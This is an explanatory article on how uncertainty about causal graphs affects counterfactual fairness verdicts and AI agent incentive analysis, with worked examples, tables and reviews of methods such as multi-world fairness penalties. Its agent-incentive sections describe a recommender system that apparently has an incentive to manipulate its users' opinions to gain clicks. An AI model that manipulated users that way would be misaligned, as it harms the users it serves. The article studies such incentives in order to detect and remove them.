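# Uncertainty about the true causal graph in fairness research and agent incentive research

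## Why do both fields depend on a causal graph that data cannot settle?

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. If schooling raises income only through the job it leads to, the graph has an arrow from schooling to job and another from job to income, but none directly from schooling to income. Normally, no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Statisticians and computer scientists use these graphs to work out what would happen if someone changed one part of a system, which is a different question from which things tend to occur together.

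Two fields apply causal graphs to automated decisions. Fairness researchers ask whether a decision about a person (a loan, a university place) depends on that person's race or sex, either directly or through something that race or sex has influenced. Researchers who study agent incentives, a branch of AI safety, ask whether a system pursuing an objective would gain by influencing something, such as its users' opinions. Both answer their questions by tracing paths of arrows in the graph, so one extra or missing arrow can change whether the analysis finds a decision fair or finds an incentive, even though the system itself is unchanged. Data alone are rarely enough to determine which graph is right.

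### From a graph to a counterfactual

A graph records what affects what, without saying how much. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable and a probability distribution over the unmodelled factors, often called noise, that account for the remaining variation. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give a small example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority predicts fraud from income. Nationality N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, income I runs from 0 to 1, and the model is

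N = noise_N

I = 0.5 + 0.2 × N + noise_I

An intervention sets a variable from outside the model or changes the rule that produces it. To make everyone an immigrant, the analyst replaces the first equation with N = 0 and leaves the second unchanged. Mean income is then 0.5, because the income noise averages zero. Making everyone a local instead gives a mean income of 0.7.

A counterfactual concerns a single person. Bob is local and has an income of 0.9. What would his income have been had he been an immigrant? The standard recipe, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps. Abduction works back from what is known about Bob to his noise terms: noise_N = 1, and noise_I = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. Action replaces the nationality equation with N = 0. Prediction runs the altered model with Bob's own noise, which gives 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. (The walk-through in the paper has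 noise_N as 0 and sets N to 1. Both are slips, though the final 0.7 is right.)

Now suppose that the authority investigates everyone with an income below 0.8. Bob is safe at 0.9, and at 0.7 he would not have been. By the standard of Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, the rule treats him unfairly. They call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for a person with protected attribute A = a and other features X = x,

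P(Ŷ(A := a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A := a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. Here Ŷ(A := a′) is the prediction after an intervention that sets A to a′. Both sides condition on the same person's actual features, so the comparison is between Bob and Bob, never between Bob and some immigrant who resembles him.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if none of its inputs is a descendant of the protected attribute, meaning that no chain of arrows in the causal graph leads from the attribute to any of them. A prediction can therefore be unfair only if the attribute is its ancestor, but that alone does not make it unfair. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers cause more accidents and also like red cars, while members of one race like red cars for reasons unrelated to their driving. An insurer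 that prices by colour alone overcharges that race, even though its formula does not include race. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that uses both colour and race in effect recovers aggressiveness, and its prices are fair. An analyst needs the graph to explain why leaving race out makes the prices less fair.

How much of the causal graph you need to know to build a fair predictor depends on which features you have measured. If some useful features are not descendants of race or sex, a rough causal ordering is enough. In their main application, records of 21,790 American law students, Kusner and colleagues judged that race and sex had influenced both entrance scores and earlier grades, so they had no observed feature to build a fair predictor from. They instead either postulated a hidden variable, "knowledge", behind the scores, or assumed that each score was the sum of race and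 sex effects and an independent error, and predicted from the errors. Either way, the fair predictor depends on unobserved quantities, which are the hardest part of the model to check.

### Graphs with a decision-maker in them

Incentive researchers start from the same structural models and assign roles to some of the nodes. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which each node is a decision, a utility or an ordinary chance variable. Arrows into the decision come from whatever the decision-maker observes. The decision has no equation until somebody supplies a policy, which is a rule from observations to decisions. An optimal policy maximises expected utility. An analyst can therefore use the diagram to ask, before training, what any sufficiently well-trained system would do.

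The first diagram describes a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. The predictor observes gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the quality of education, which in turn affects the grade. Gender has no effect on grades in this imaginary cohort. Utility is the accuracy of the prediction.

A variable has a response incentive if, for every optimal policy, some intervention on the variable changes the decision under some setting of the noise. To check whether a diagram allows one, the analyst first deletes the arrow from every useless observation to the decision. An observation is useless if the graph makes it independent of the utility downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations. The diagram allows a response incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path from that variable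 to the decision remains. Here the analyst deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction but keeps the one from high school. Race still reaches the prediction through high school, so the diagram allows a response incentive on race but not on gender. Removing high school from the predictor's inputs would remove the path from race as well.

The path shows only that the incentive is possible. Some set of equations that fits the diagram produces the incentive, but another set might make it negligible or absent.

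Everitt and colleagues then connect this to fairness by proving (Theorem 14) that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a protected attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. If some optimal policy is fair, the set of decisions it might take stays the same when the attribute changes, even if it chooses among them at random. A new policy that always takes the first decision in that set, under a fixed ordering of all decisions, therefore never changes its decision with the attribute. The new policy is still optimal, because an optimal policy randomises only among equally good options, so the attribute has no response incentive. Conversely, if there is no response incentive, some optimal policy never responds to the attribute and is therefore fair.

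This is stricter than the ancestor test. Gender and race are both ancestors of the predicted grade, since gender is one of the inputs, so a predictor could be unfair on either count. Only for race can the pursuit of accuracy itself require unfairness. (The theorem is about optimal policies. A badly trained predictor may discriminate by gender for no gain at all.)

The other diagram describes a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The user's original opinions feed a model of those opinions, which the system observes. The posts it picks influence the user's later opinions, and posts and later opinions together determine clicks. Does the system have a reason to work on the user's opinions? Everitt and colleagues say that there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for all optimal policies,

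E[utility(X := X(D := d)) | observations] ≠ E[utility | observations]

for some alternative decision d. The left side looks forbidding, but the idea is modest. Let X take the value it would have had under d, let everything else follow the decision the system actually took, and see whether expected utility moves. If it does, the decision matters by way of X.

This incentive is possible for a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The user's later opinions and clicks both lie on such a path. The user's original opinions do not, because no arrow leads to them from the system's decision, even though changing them would increase its utility. A variable that the system changes only as a side effect, with no onward path to utility, does not count either. The proposed repair is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained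 model of the user's original preferences. This cuts the path through later opinions in the graph, but whether it does so in a real system is disputed.

### The arrows

So both kinds of verdict depend on whether a path exists. A modeller can be wrong about the arrows, the hidden variables, the equations, which variables to include and, when analysing incentives, which nodes are agents. Evidence that rules out one of these mistakes may have no bearing on the others.

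Take the arrows first, with three variables, A, B and C. Suppose that A and C are correlated and that the correlation vanishes among cases with the same value of B. Three graphs fit:

- A → B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C

All three graphs imply only that A is independent of C given B, so no amount of observational data can tell them apart. If A is a protected attribute and C is a decision, the decision can be unfair only under the top graph. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gave the graphical criterion for membership. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same places where arrows from two unconnected variables point into a third. The graph A → B ← C fails the second condition, so it belongs to a different class. In that graph,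 A and C are independent overall but become dependent among cases with the same B.

The number of candidate graphs grows fast with the number of variables. Three variables allow 25 acyclic graphs, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, according to *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, used a computer to sort the ten-variable graphs into about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ classes. The average class has only 3.7 members, and 27.5% of classes have just one. Small classes help when learning a graph from data, but the one-member classes hold only about 7% of the graphs.

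The averages also give equal weight to every possible graph, and most possible graphs have many arrows. Useful causal structures are probably sparser. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) prove that the expected class size grows almost exponentially with the number of variables for sparse random graphs in which each variable has a bounded number of neighbours on average. Their proof uses the fact that if a variable has only one cause, and that cause has no causes of its own, the arrow between them can be reversed without changing any independence. A sparse graph contains many such arrows with no endpoints in common, and k of them give at least 2^k equivalent graphs.

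Background knowledge removes some of this ambiguity. A person's income cannot change their place of birth, and if A in the example is fixed at birth, with nothing before it in the graph, only A → B → C remains possible. Assumptions about the form of the equations can settle the direction of more arrows. Better software also helps, but it cannot supply information that the data lack. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents help people choose and run algorithms for causal discovery, the inference of graphs from observations or experiments. The system's causal claims still depend on the assumptions that the user has approved.

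Everitt and colleagues show in an appendix that a single arrow can reverse the verdict on an agent's incentives. In a simplified example, a recommender shows a calm post (0) or a polarising one (1), and the user's later opinion copies the post. In one diagram, an arrow runs from opinion to clicks, and clicks copy the opinion. In the other, that arrow is missing and clicks copy the post directly. Under any policy, both diagrams produce the same log, with post, opinion and clicks all 0 after a calm post and all 1 after a polarising one. In both, the optimal choice is the polarising post, which earns one click.

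If the calm post acted on opinion alone, the opinion would become 0 in both diagrams. In the diagram with an arrow from opinion to clicks, the click would be lost, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, and therefore a reason to manipulate its user. In the diagram without that arrow, the click would stay, so the system has no such incentive. Even a randomised trial of posts would not tell the diagrams apart, because post, opinion and clicks move together in both. An experimenter would have to change the opinion while holding the post fixed.

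Reversing an arrow can also create or remove a response incentive. If Y causes X, and a system benefits from observing X, then its optimal policy may have to respond to Y. If X causes Y instead, intervening on Y never affects the decision. Yet the two graphs can produce the same joint distribution under every policy. When Y is a protected attribute, Theorem 14 implies that every optimal policy may be unfair in the first graph, while some optimal policy is fair in the second.

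### The hidden variables

A hidden confounder is an unmeasured common cause of two measured variables. Return to Bob, and suppose that nationality has no effect on income whatever. Some family circumstance H (how long his parents had been settled in the country, perhaps) determines both:

N = H

I = 0.5 + 0.2 × H + noise_I

If H has the distribution that nationality had before, this model produces exactly the same joint distribution of nationality and income, with locals still averaging 0.7 and immigrants 0.5. But the three steps now give a different result. Abduction gives H = 1 and noise_I = 0.2. Action sets N to 0 and leaves H unchanged, because H is a cause of nationality and not an effect. Prediction gives 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. Bob's income is therefore above the 0.8 cut-off in both worlds, and the rule that was unfair under the first model is fair under this one. In principle an experiment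 could decide between the two models, since assigning nationality at random would shift average income by 0.2 in the first and not at all in the second, but no tax authority can run such an experiment.

Bob's case is not unusual. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that the distribution of observations never determines the results of all interventions unless the analyst first restricts the set of permissible models. Hidden causes also make the equivalence classes far larger. Jahn and colleagues show that, for random graphs on n variables that allow unmeasured common causes, the expected class size is at least 2 raised to a constant multiple of n². Graphs in the same class differ only in the direction of some arrows when there are no hidden causes, but hidden causes allow them to differ in which pairs of variables they connect. Observations may then leave open whether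 there is any arrow between two variables, which was the question in Bob's case.

Hidden variables also enter through how a dataset was selected. Law school records cover only admitted students, and admission may itself depend on race and sex. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that this makes a counterfactual about a student born with a different sex hard to interpret, because that person might never have been admitted, and nobody can identify which students would have been admitted in both cases. A model fitted to the admitted students will still return a number for each of them, but on this argument the number has no correct causal interpretation.

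### The equations

Even if experiments had settled every arrow in the causal graph and ruled out every hidden cause, verdicts about individuals would still be open. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) shows why with an imaginary randomised drug trial. A patient's health after dose t averages 10 × sin(πt/14), with noise of variance 1. Alice took dose 4, which gives 7.8 on average, and ended up at 5. The trial cannot determine how she would have fared on dose 6, where the average is 9.7.

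If the noise simply adds to the average, Alice carries her shortfall of 2.8 with her and reaches 6.9. But let the noise change sign for doses above 5. Since it is symmetric around zero, every dose produces the same spread of outcomes as before, and the trial results come out the same. Alice's shortfall becomes a surplus, and her health on dose 6 would have been 12.6. The graph is the same in both cases, and so is the result of every possible experiment. (De Lara gives the equations and the example patient; the two figures for Alice follow from them.)

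The same trick works on Bob. Keep the arrow from nationality to income and let the noise, which the original example draws from a symmetric bell curve, count negatively for immigrants. Average incomes and their spread do not change. Bob's noise of 0.2 now counts against him, and his income as an immigrant would have been 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. With an actual income of 0.9, Bob faces no investigation at a cut-off of 0.8 or of 0.6. His counterfactual treatment depends on the model:

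| Model | Bob's income as an immigrant | Cut-off at 0.8 | Cut-off at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality affects income; noise carries over | 0.7 | investigation | no investigation |
| Hidden common cause; no arrow | 0.9 | no investigation | no investigation |
| Nationality affects income; noise changes sign | 0.3 | investigation | investigation |

If an experiment on nationality were possible, it would distinguish the middle row from the other two, but it could never distinguish the top row from the bottom one. At a cut-off of 0.6, the top and bottom rows lead to different conclusions about whether Bob was treated unfairly.

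*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) explains that no dataset contains the joint distribution of a person's outcomes across different worlds, because nobody ever observes the same person under both values of the attribute. In an example from *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024), the missing information is a single number. Suppose a score has a bell-shaped distribution in each of two groups, and a predictor uses the score after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The predictions then have the same distribution in both groups, a property called demographic parity. Whether they are fair to an individual depends on ρ, the correlation between the score a person has and the score the same person would have had in the other group. The predictor is fair if ρ is 1, because the standardised score is then the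 same in both worlds, and unfair if ρ is lower. Experiments can be used to estimate the means and standard deviations, but not ρ.

One response is to give up on individual counterfactuals. In 2000 the statistician Philip Dawid called such claims "metaphysical" and urged researchers to stick to the effects of interventions. But Kusner and colleagues point out that a rule under which race has no effect on average might still discriminate strongly against half of the people and strongly in favour of the other half. Insisting that it does not is itself a counterfactual claim. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) similarly argues that non-trivial statements about fairness to an individual need assumptions that span the actual and counterfactual worlds. The case for keeping counterfactuals seems sound, provided that their users admit, as Kusner and colleagues did, that what remains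 after a model has passed its testable implications is conjecture. If several conjectures look reasonable, a designer can ask for a predictor that is approximately fair under all of them.

Incentive analysis is less affected by this problem because its path tests hold whatever the equations are, but they show only that an incentive is possible. For example, a path from posts through opinions to clicks shows that a motive to manipulate could exist. Whether it exists in a given system, and how strong it is, depends on equations that the diagram leaves out.

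### The variables and the agents

Researchers have to choose the nodes of a causal graph before they can draw its arrows, and in fairness research race is the hard case. Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific changes, which may each be possible alone but are impossible together. Experiments that randomise the names on job applications make only one of these changes, to the race an employer perceives. The result of the ancestor test can depend on which change is meant. The race a person is born into may affect their schooling, but the name on a later job application cannot. An employer who selects on schooling would therefore pass the test for perceived race but could fail it for race from birth, even with the same applicants and the same rule.

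Incentive diagrams involve similar choices. The recommender example has separate nodes for the user's opinions before and after the posts. A modeller who instead drew a single "opinions" node upstream of the decision would find no path from posts through opinions to clicks, and so would report no incentive to manipulate the user.

It is also not obvious which nodes should count as decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) observes that modellers often just assume the answer, and that a wrong model can lead to mistakes in the safety analysis. It proposes, roughly, that a system is an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The grade predictor qualifies if the university keeps retraining it for accuracy. A fixed formula that a committee wrote years ago does not, because it would stay the same even if its predictions had different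 effects. The arrows between race, school and predicted grade can be the same in both cases, and we can still ask whether the formula is fair to an applicant. But the formula has no policy to optimise, so a response incentive read off its diagram would not be the incentive of any agent.

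## Can one predictor be fair under several rival causal models?

The designer of Bob's fraud detector has several causal models that fit the same data but lead to different verdicts, and has no way to choose among them. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) propose training one predictor to be approximately fair under every causal model on a list, so that the designer doesn't have to choose one. They call the rival models "worlds". The same four researchers had introduced counterfactual fairness earlier that year.

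The running example is a university that predicts which students will graduate on time, to fill an honours programme. In the starting model, race affects whether a student needs a job, the job affects study hours, and study hours affect graduation. A hidden variable, motivation, affects both study hours and graduation. Experts could dispute this model in three ways. They might want different arrows, such as one from race directly to study hours. They might disagree about the hidden variables, and so about how much of a student's record is signal rather than noise. Or they might disagree about which paths are unfair. A strict meritocrat could say that students are responsible for their study hours, so the analyst should keep those hours at their actual value when imagining a student with another race. This last dispute is moral, so no experiment could settle it, but it changes the counterfactuals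 just as a missing arrow would.

### Exact fairness in every world

Why not simply require counterfactual fairness in all the worlds at once? Take Bob's income again, and let the family circumstance H coincide with nationality for everyone:

N = H

I = 0.5 + b × N + (0.2 − b) × H + noise_I

Locals average 0.7 and immigrants 0.5 whatever the value of b, so no amount of data on nationality and income can determine b. Setting b to 0.2 or 0 gives the two earlier models. Bob, who earns 0.9, would have earned 0.7 as an immigrant if b is 0.2, and 0.9 if b is 0. If b is 0.5, he would have earned 0.4, and nationality has a larger effect than the gap between the averages because the family circumstance masks part of it.

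A predictor that is exactly fair in all three worlds must give an immigrant the same score at incomes of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4, because each score must match Bob's actual score. The same holds for people who start from other incomes, so a predictor that rises or falls steadily with income can't be exactly fair in all three worlds. Each additional value of b adds more scores that must match. As Russell and colleagues argue, only a constant predictor is left in the limit, and it is both fair and useless because it gives everybody the same score.

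Fairness under several causal models is harder to achieve when a model has a hidden variable that the data do not determine, because the model then gives each person a distribution of counterfactual features instead of a single set. If that distribution covers every possible value, as it does with Gaussian noise, two models may be enough to force the predictor to give everyone the same output.

The only features a predictor may use freely are those that do not descend from the protected attribute in any of the rival causal models. Kusner and colleagues found no such feature in their law school data.

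### Fairness with a tolerance

Russell and colleagues therefore relax the definition. Let f(x, a) be the score of a person with features x and protected attribute a, and let x(A := a′) be the features that this person would have had with attribute a′. If the causal model gives a single answer for those features, the predictor is (ε, 0)-approximately counterfactually fair when

|f(x, a) − f(x(A := a′), a′)| ≤ ε

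for every person and every other value a′. If the model gives a spread of answers, the gap has to stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given what is known about the person. That is (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness. So ε is the largest acceptable change in the score, and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it.

Suppose the score is income and ε is 0.1. The gaps in the three worlds are 0.2, 0 and 0.5, so the predictor fails in two of them. If the score is instead w × income, the gaps become 0.2|w|, 0 and 0.5|w|, and the predictor meets the limit in all three worlds only if |w| is at most 0.2. The third world sets this bound, and without it |w| could be as high as 0.5.

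The formula may also use nationality, which helps here. If the prediction is 0.4 × income, minus 0.1 for locals, the gaps are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.1. All are within the limit, even though the weight on income has doubled. The subtraction overcorrects in the world where nationality has no effect and undercorrects in the world where it has a large one, but the tolerance is just wide enough for both errors.

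However, scores that differ by less than the tolerance can still lead to different decisions. With w = 0.2, a tax authority that investigates everyone with a score below 0.16 selects exactly the people with incomes below 0.8, as the original rule did. In the first world, Bob's score would drop from 0.18 to 0.14, well within the tolerance, but he would still be investigated only as an immigrant. If decisions depend on a cut-off, the designer needs to test the decisions rather than just the scores.

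### Training the predictor

The training method adds a penalty for unfairness to the usual measure of error. For n people and m worlds, it looks for the predictor f that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ, aᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_a′ μⱼ(i, a′)

where i runs over people, j over worlds and a′ over the other values of the protected attribute. The penalty for person i in world j is

μⱼ(i, a′) = max{0, gap − ε}

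with the gap computed from world j's counterfactuals. This is a hinge: it stays at zero while the gap is within the tolerance and then grows in proportion to the excess. With income as the score, the three penalties are 0.1, 0 and 0.4. At w = 0.5 they are 0, 0 and 0.15, and at w = 0.2 they all vanish. For a world with a spread of counterfactuals, the method draws samples and averages the hinge over them.

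The number λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for fairness. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Fit each causal model on the list to the data.
2. Use each model to generate every person's counterfactual features.
3. For each λ on a grid, train a predictor by gradient descent on random batches of people and their counterfactuals.
4. Keep the predictor with the smallest λ that meets the fairness condition.

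The causal models are needed only during training. Afterwards, the predictor scores applicants from the ordinary inputs, without the estimate of each applicant's hidden "knowledge" that the earlier method required.

For predictors that are linear in their weights, the expected penalty is convex in the weights, not linear as Russell and colleagues say. In the example, the third world's penalty is flat for |w| up to 0.2 and rises on both sides. The result that Russell and colleagues wanted still holds, because a sum of convex functions is convex. If the loss is convex too, standard methods can find the best predictor overall without getting stuck at a merely local optimum.

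### The law school and COMPAS experiments

The first experiment again uses the law school records from 163 schools, but includes only black and white students. The predictor estimates first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance scores. The two worlds are Kusner and colleagues' models, one with independent errors and the other with unobserved knowledge that affects the scores.

The second experiment predicts reoffending among people awaiting a hearing in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had published their records, including scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending. Both worlds contain two hidden factors, juvenile and adult criminality. The worlds differ over a set of arrows that, going by the printed equations, run from the criminal record and the type of crime to the COMPAS score.

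In both experiments the researchers trained on a random 80% of the data, tested on the other 20% and averaged the results over five runs. They chose the smallest λ for which the fairness condition held for 95% of individuals in both worlds. As ε shrank, the law school predictor's error rose from that of an unconstrained predictor towards that of a constant one. On the COMPAS data, both logistic regression and a three-layer neural network clearly beat the constant predictor at small δ, and came close to the unconstrained accuracy as ε grew. The researchers plotted the loss of accuracy as curves but didn't print the numbers.

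So useful predictors exist between the two extremes, at least for these pairs of worlds. But the guarantee is weaker than the definition, because the experiments leave out one person in twenty, while the definition covers everybody. Where δ is 0.5, as in some of the runs, a person the guarantee covers may still have an even chance of a gap larger than ε. The worlds are also similar to one another. All of them treat race as a variable without causes, so none resembles the world in which a hidden family circumstance affects both Bob's nationality and his income.

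### Averaging over worlds or guarding against the worst

Russell and colleagues reject the Bayesian approach of giving each world a probability and averaging across worlds, for two reasons. First, if one builds a fair predictor for each world and averages their predictions, the result may be very unfair in one world, or even in all of them. Second, a regulator may ask for evidence that the worst violation in any plausible world is small, and an average does not provide that evidence.

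For example, suppose the worlds with gaps of 0.2, 0 and 0.5 have probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The mean gap is then only 0.14, even though the gap in the third world is 0.5. A designer who applied the limit of 0.1 to the mean gap would accept any w up to about 0.71, and at w = 0.71 the gap in the third world is 0.36.

But this counts only against reporting the mean alone. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, a 2026 survey, splits the uncertainty in a Bayesian average into a part within each graph and a part between graphs. In the example, the standard deviation between worlds is 0.15, which is larger than the mean, so reporting it would show that the worlds disagree. Choosing the probability of each world is a harder problem. The three worlds predict the same data on nationality and income, so those data can never change the probabilities the analyst first assumed.

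The two approaches are also more similar than they sound. The training objective adds up the penalties with equal weight, which amounts to averaging over worlds. The last step of the algorithm provides the protection in each world by rejecting any λ that fails in one of them. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, puts the worst case into the penalty itself by taking the maximum over several candidate ways of adjusting for other variables. For very long lists of models, Russell and colleagues suggest averaging the expected unfairness over worlds, but leave this to future work.

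A weakness of worst-case protection is that one far-fetched model on the list can determine the result. For example, adding a fourth world in which nationality shifts income by 1 lowers the largest permissible w from 0.2 to 0.1, however implausible that world is.

In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise on a related problem, recourse, which means advising rejected applicants what to change to be accepted. In one of their examples, the data do not show whether savings reduce a mortgage applicant's debt or debt prevents saving. The least demanding advice under each graph fails under the other, while slightly more demanding advice to change both works under either. Their strict rule allows advice only if it works under every candidate graph. Their relaxed rule requires advice to work under graphs that together hold at least a set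 share of the total weight. It counts successes instead of averaging scores, so a large success under one graph cannot offset failures under others.

In a simulation with 20 variables and 20 candidate graphs, the strict rule produced advice for 341 of 1,000 people, and the advice worked for 251 of them. Relaxing the requirement to 80% of the graphs raised the number who got advice to 436 but reduced the successes to 184. Advice could now fail under up to four graphs, and the true graph could be one of them. In a simulated loan study, by contrast, relaxing the rule increased the number of successes. With eight candidate graphs and no option of changing savings directly, the strict rule produced advice for only 19 of 1,000 applicants, while the relaxed rule, which required advice to work under half the graphs, produced it for 202.

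The worst-case rule seems the better default when there are only a few credible models. With many models, it may allow so few predictors that some weighting of the models is worth the risk.

Averaging also has the advantage that nobody needs to write a list. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, trained a neural network on data from about 1.5 million randomly generated causal mechanisms. For each one, they also generated the outcomes that would have followed without the protected attribute's influence, and the network learned to predict these from the biased data. Given a new dataset, it approximates

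p(fair outcome | features, data) ∝ ∫ p(fair outcome | features, φ) p(data | φ) p(φ) dφ

where φ ranges over structural causal models. The term p(φ) is the weight that each model has before any data arrive, and the generator of the synthetic data fixes it. In that generator the protected attribute never has a cause. The world in which a family circumstance determines Bob's nationality thus has a weight of zero, and no dataset can raise it.

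### Pooling the models of several experts

One can also merge the rival models first. Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, treat each expert's graph as a set of votes on arrows. Simple majority voting can produce a loop even when no expert drew one. If three experts draw A → B → C, B → C → A and C → A → B, the arrows A → B, B → C and C → A each get two votes out of three, and together they form a loop. Richard Bradley, Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2014 that, with three or more variables, no voting rule can simultaneously accept every set of acyclic graphs, always return an acyclic one, treat all arrows even-handedly and avoid making one expert a dictator. Zennaro and Ivanovska give up even-handedness by considering the arrows nearest the predictor first and skipping any that would close a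 loop.

To make the pooled predictor fair, they remove gender and everything that descends from it. The result depends on whether they do this before or after the vote. In their toy example, a computer science department wants to predict which PhD applicants to admit, and two professors, Alice and Bob (unrelated to the patient and the taxpayer), each draw a graph. Both think that gender affects job experience and that an applicant's earlier department affects their final mark. Only Alice adds an arrow from gender to department, and only Bob uses age as an input. An arrow survives the vote only if both drew it.

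- **Removal first.** Job experience, department and mark all descend from gender in Alice's graph, so they go. Age has only Bob's vote. The predictor may use nothing but the cover letter.
- **Vote first.** Alice's arrow from gender to department fails for want of a second vote. Only gender and job experience then go, and the predictor may use department, mark and cover letter.

Removing first amounts to the worst-case rule, so a single unreliable expert who draws arrows from gender to everything would leave the predictor with no inputs. Voting first keeps more information, but it guarantees fairness only in the pooled graph. If Alice is right, gender still affects the score through department and mark. The voting rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects discrimination, since Bob can remove Alice's arrow by not drawing it.

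Zennaro and Ivanovska's second paper, *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018), adds the equations. For each expert's model, the decision-maker keeps the applicant's own values for the inputs that passed the fairness test, repeatedly simulates the other inputs with random draws, and averages the resulting scores. This is a Monte Carlo method. The decision-maker can then pool the experts' averages into one prediction.

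In the toy example, two applicants differ in gender. Alice's original model scores them 4.720 and 2.720, and Bob's scores them 3.340 and 2.840. (Alice's printed equation gives 3.22 instead of 4.720; a weight of 2 on gender reproduces the published figure.) After the simulation, Alice's model gives both applicants 3.022 and Bob's gives both 2.312, so the gap between the applicants is gone, but the professors still disagree about how good they are. The simulation takes the set of fair inputs as given, so a mistake in the vote over arrows carries through to the final scores.

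### Who supplies the list?

All these methods except *FairPFN* start from models that somebody has written down. In the published reviews of *When Worlds Collide*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017, one reviewer made this the main objection. The reviewer said that most researchers in the field take not knowing the true causal model to mean having only data, whereas the paper assumes a list of candidate models. The authors replied that experts or causal discovery algorithms could provide the list. The reviewer was not persuaded, because such algorithms almost never settle on a single graph, and even a single graph lacks the equations and noise distributions that counterfactuals require.

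The reviewer overstates one point, since the algorithm estimates the numerical parameters from the data. But someone still has to choose the form of the equations, and that choice can determine the verdict even when the graph is certain, as it did for Bob's income when the noise changed sign. Another reviewer made a similar point about hidden variables and asked for tests with many more worlds. A third asked how to weigh the models against one another.

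*Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables* (2024) uses the method's approximate definition to measure fairness. Valério and colleagues replace the method's hand-written list of graphs with many graphs learned from data. Incentive researchers have also advised modellers to repeat an analysis over several graphs, but did not provide a procedure for combining the results.

In a Cambridge master's thesis, *Fairness in Machine Learning with Causal Reasoning*, Ball (2018) tested the multi-world penalty when the true model is not among the candidates. Ball simulated data from a known model and applied the penalty with two wrong models, one with extra arrows and one with missing arrows. Ball measured unfairness as the change in predictions when the protected attribute changes, divided by the change in the actual outcomes. A score of 0 is perfectly fair, and an unconstrained predictor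 scores about 1.

| Predictor | Unfairness in the true world | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1.002 | 0.622 |
| Correct causal model | 0.004 | 2.861 |
| Wrong model with extra arrows | 0.164 | 2.442 |
| Wrong model with missing arrows | 0.659 | 1.431 |
| Multi-world penalty, both wrong models | 0.162 | 4.595 |

The multi-world predictor's unfairness was only 0.003 and 0.001 in the two listed worlds, but more than fifty times as high in the true world. An auditor who checked it against the list would have found almost no unfairness. It was about as fair as the better of the two wrong models and much fairer than the worse one, which is useful to a designer who cannot tell them apart. However, its prediction error was nearly twice that of the better wrong model. These results come from one simulation. The single-model predictors also used inferred noise terms and the multi-world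 predictor did not, so the difference in error may not be due to the extra world alone.

Ball also points out that nobody has explained how to choose ε, the amount of unfairness to tolerate. In Ball's variant of the method, loosening the tolerance to around 1 made decisions surprisingly fair in the true world. When the listed worlds are wrong, a stricter limit on unfairness in those worlds does not necessarily make the predictor fairer to real people.

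## Can fairness be judged when the graph is learned from data?

An analyst without a list of rival models can try to learn the graph from data with a causal discovery algorithm. These algorithms usually return a partly directed graph, in which some edges are arrows and others are plain lines. A plain line means that two variables are directly connected, but that graphs with the arrow pointing either way fit the data. The ambiguity is harmless if none of the plain lines affects which variables descend from race or sex. Otherwise, a fairness verdict may depend on which directions the analyst chooses for those lines.

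### What discovery algorithms can learn

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by connecting every pair of variables. It removes a connection whenever the two variables are independent given some set of the others. It then looks for pairs that are both connected to a third variable but not to each other. If the third variable was not in the set that made the pair independent, arrows must run from both into it. The algorithm adds further arrows where the opposite direction would create a loop or another such meeting of arrows. In the earlier example where A and C are independent given B, it ends with A — B — C and no arrows.

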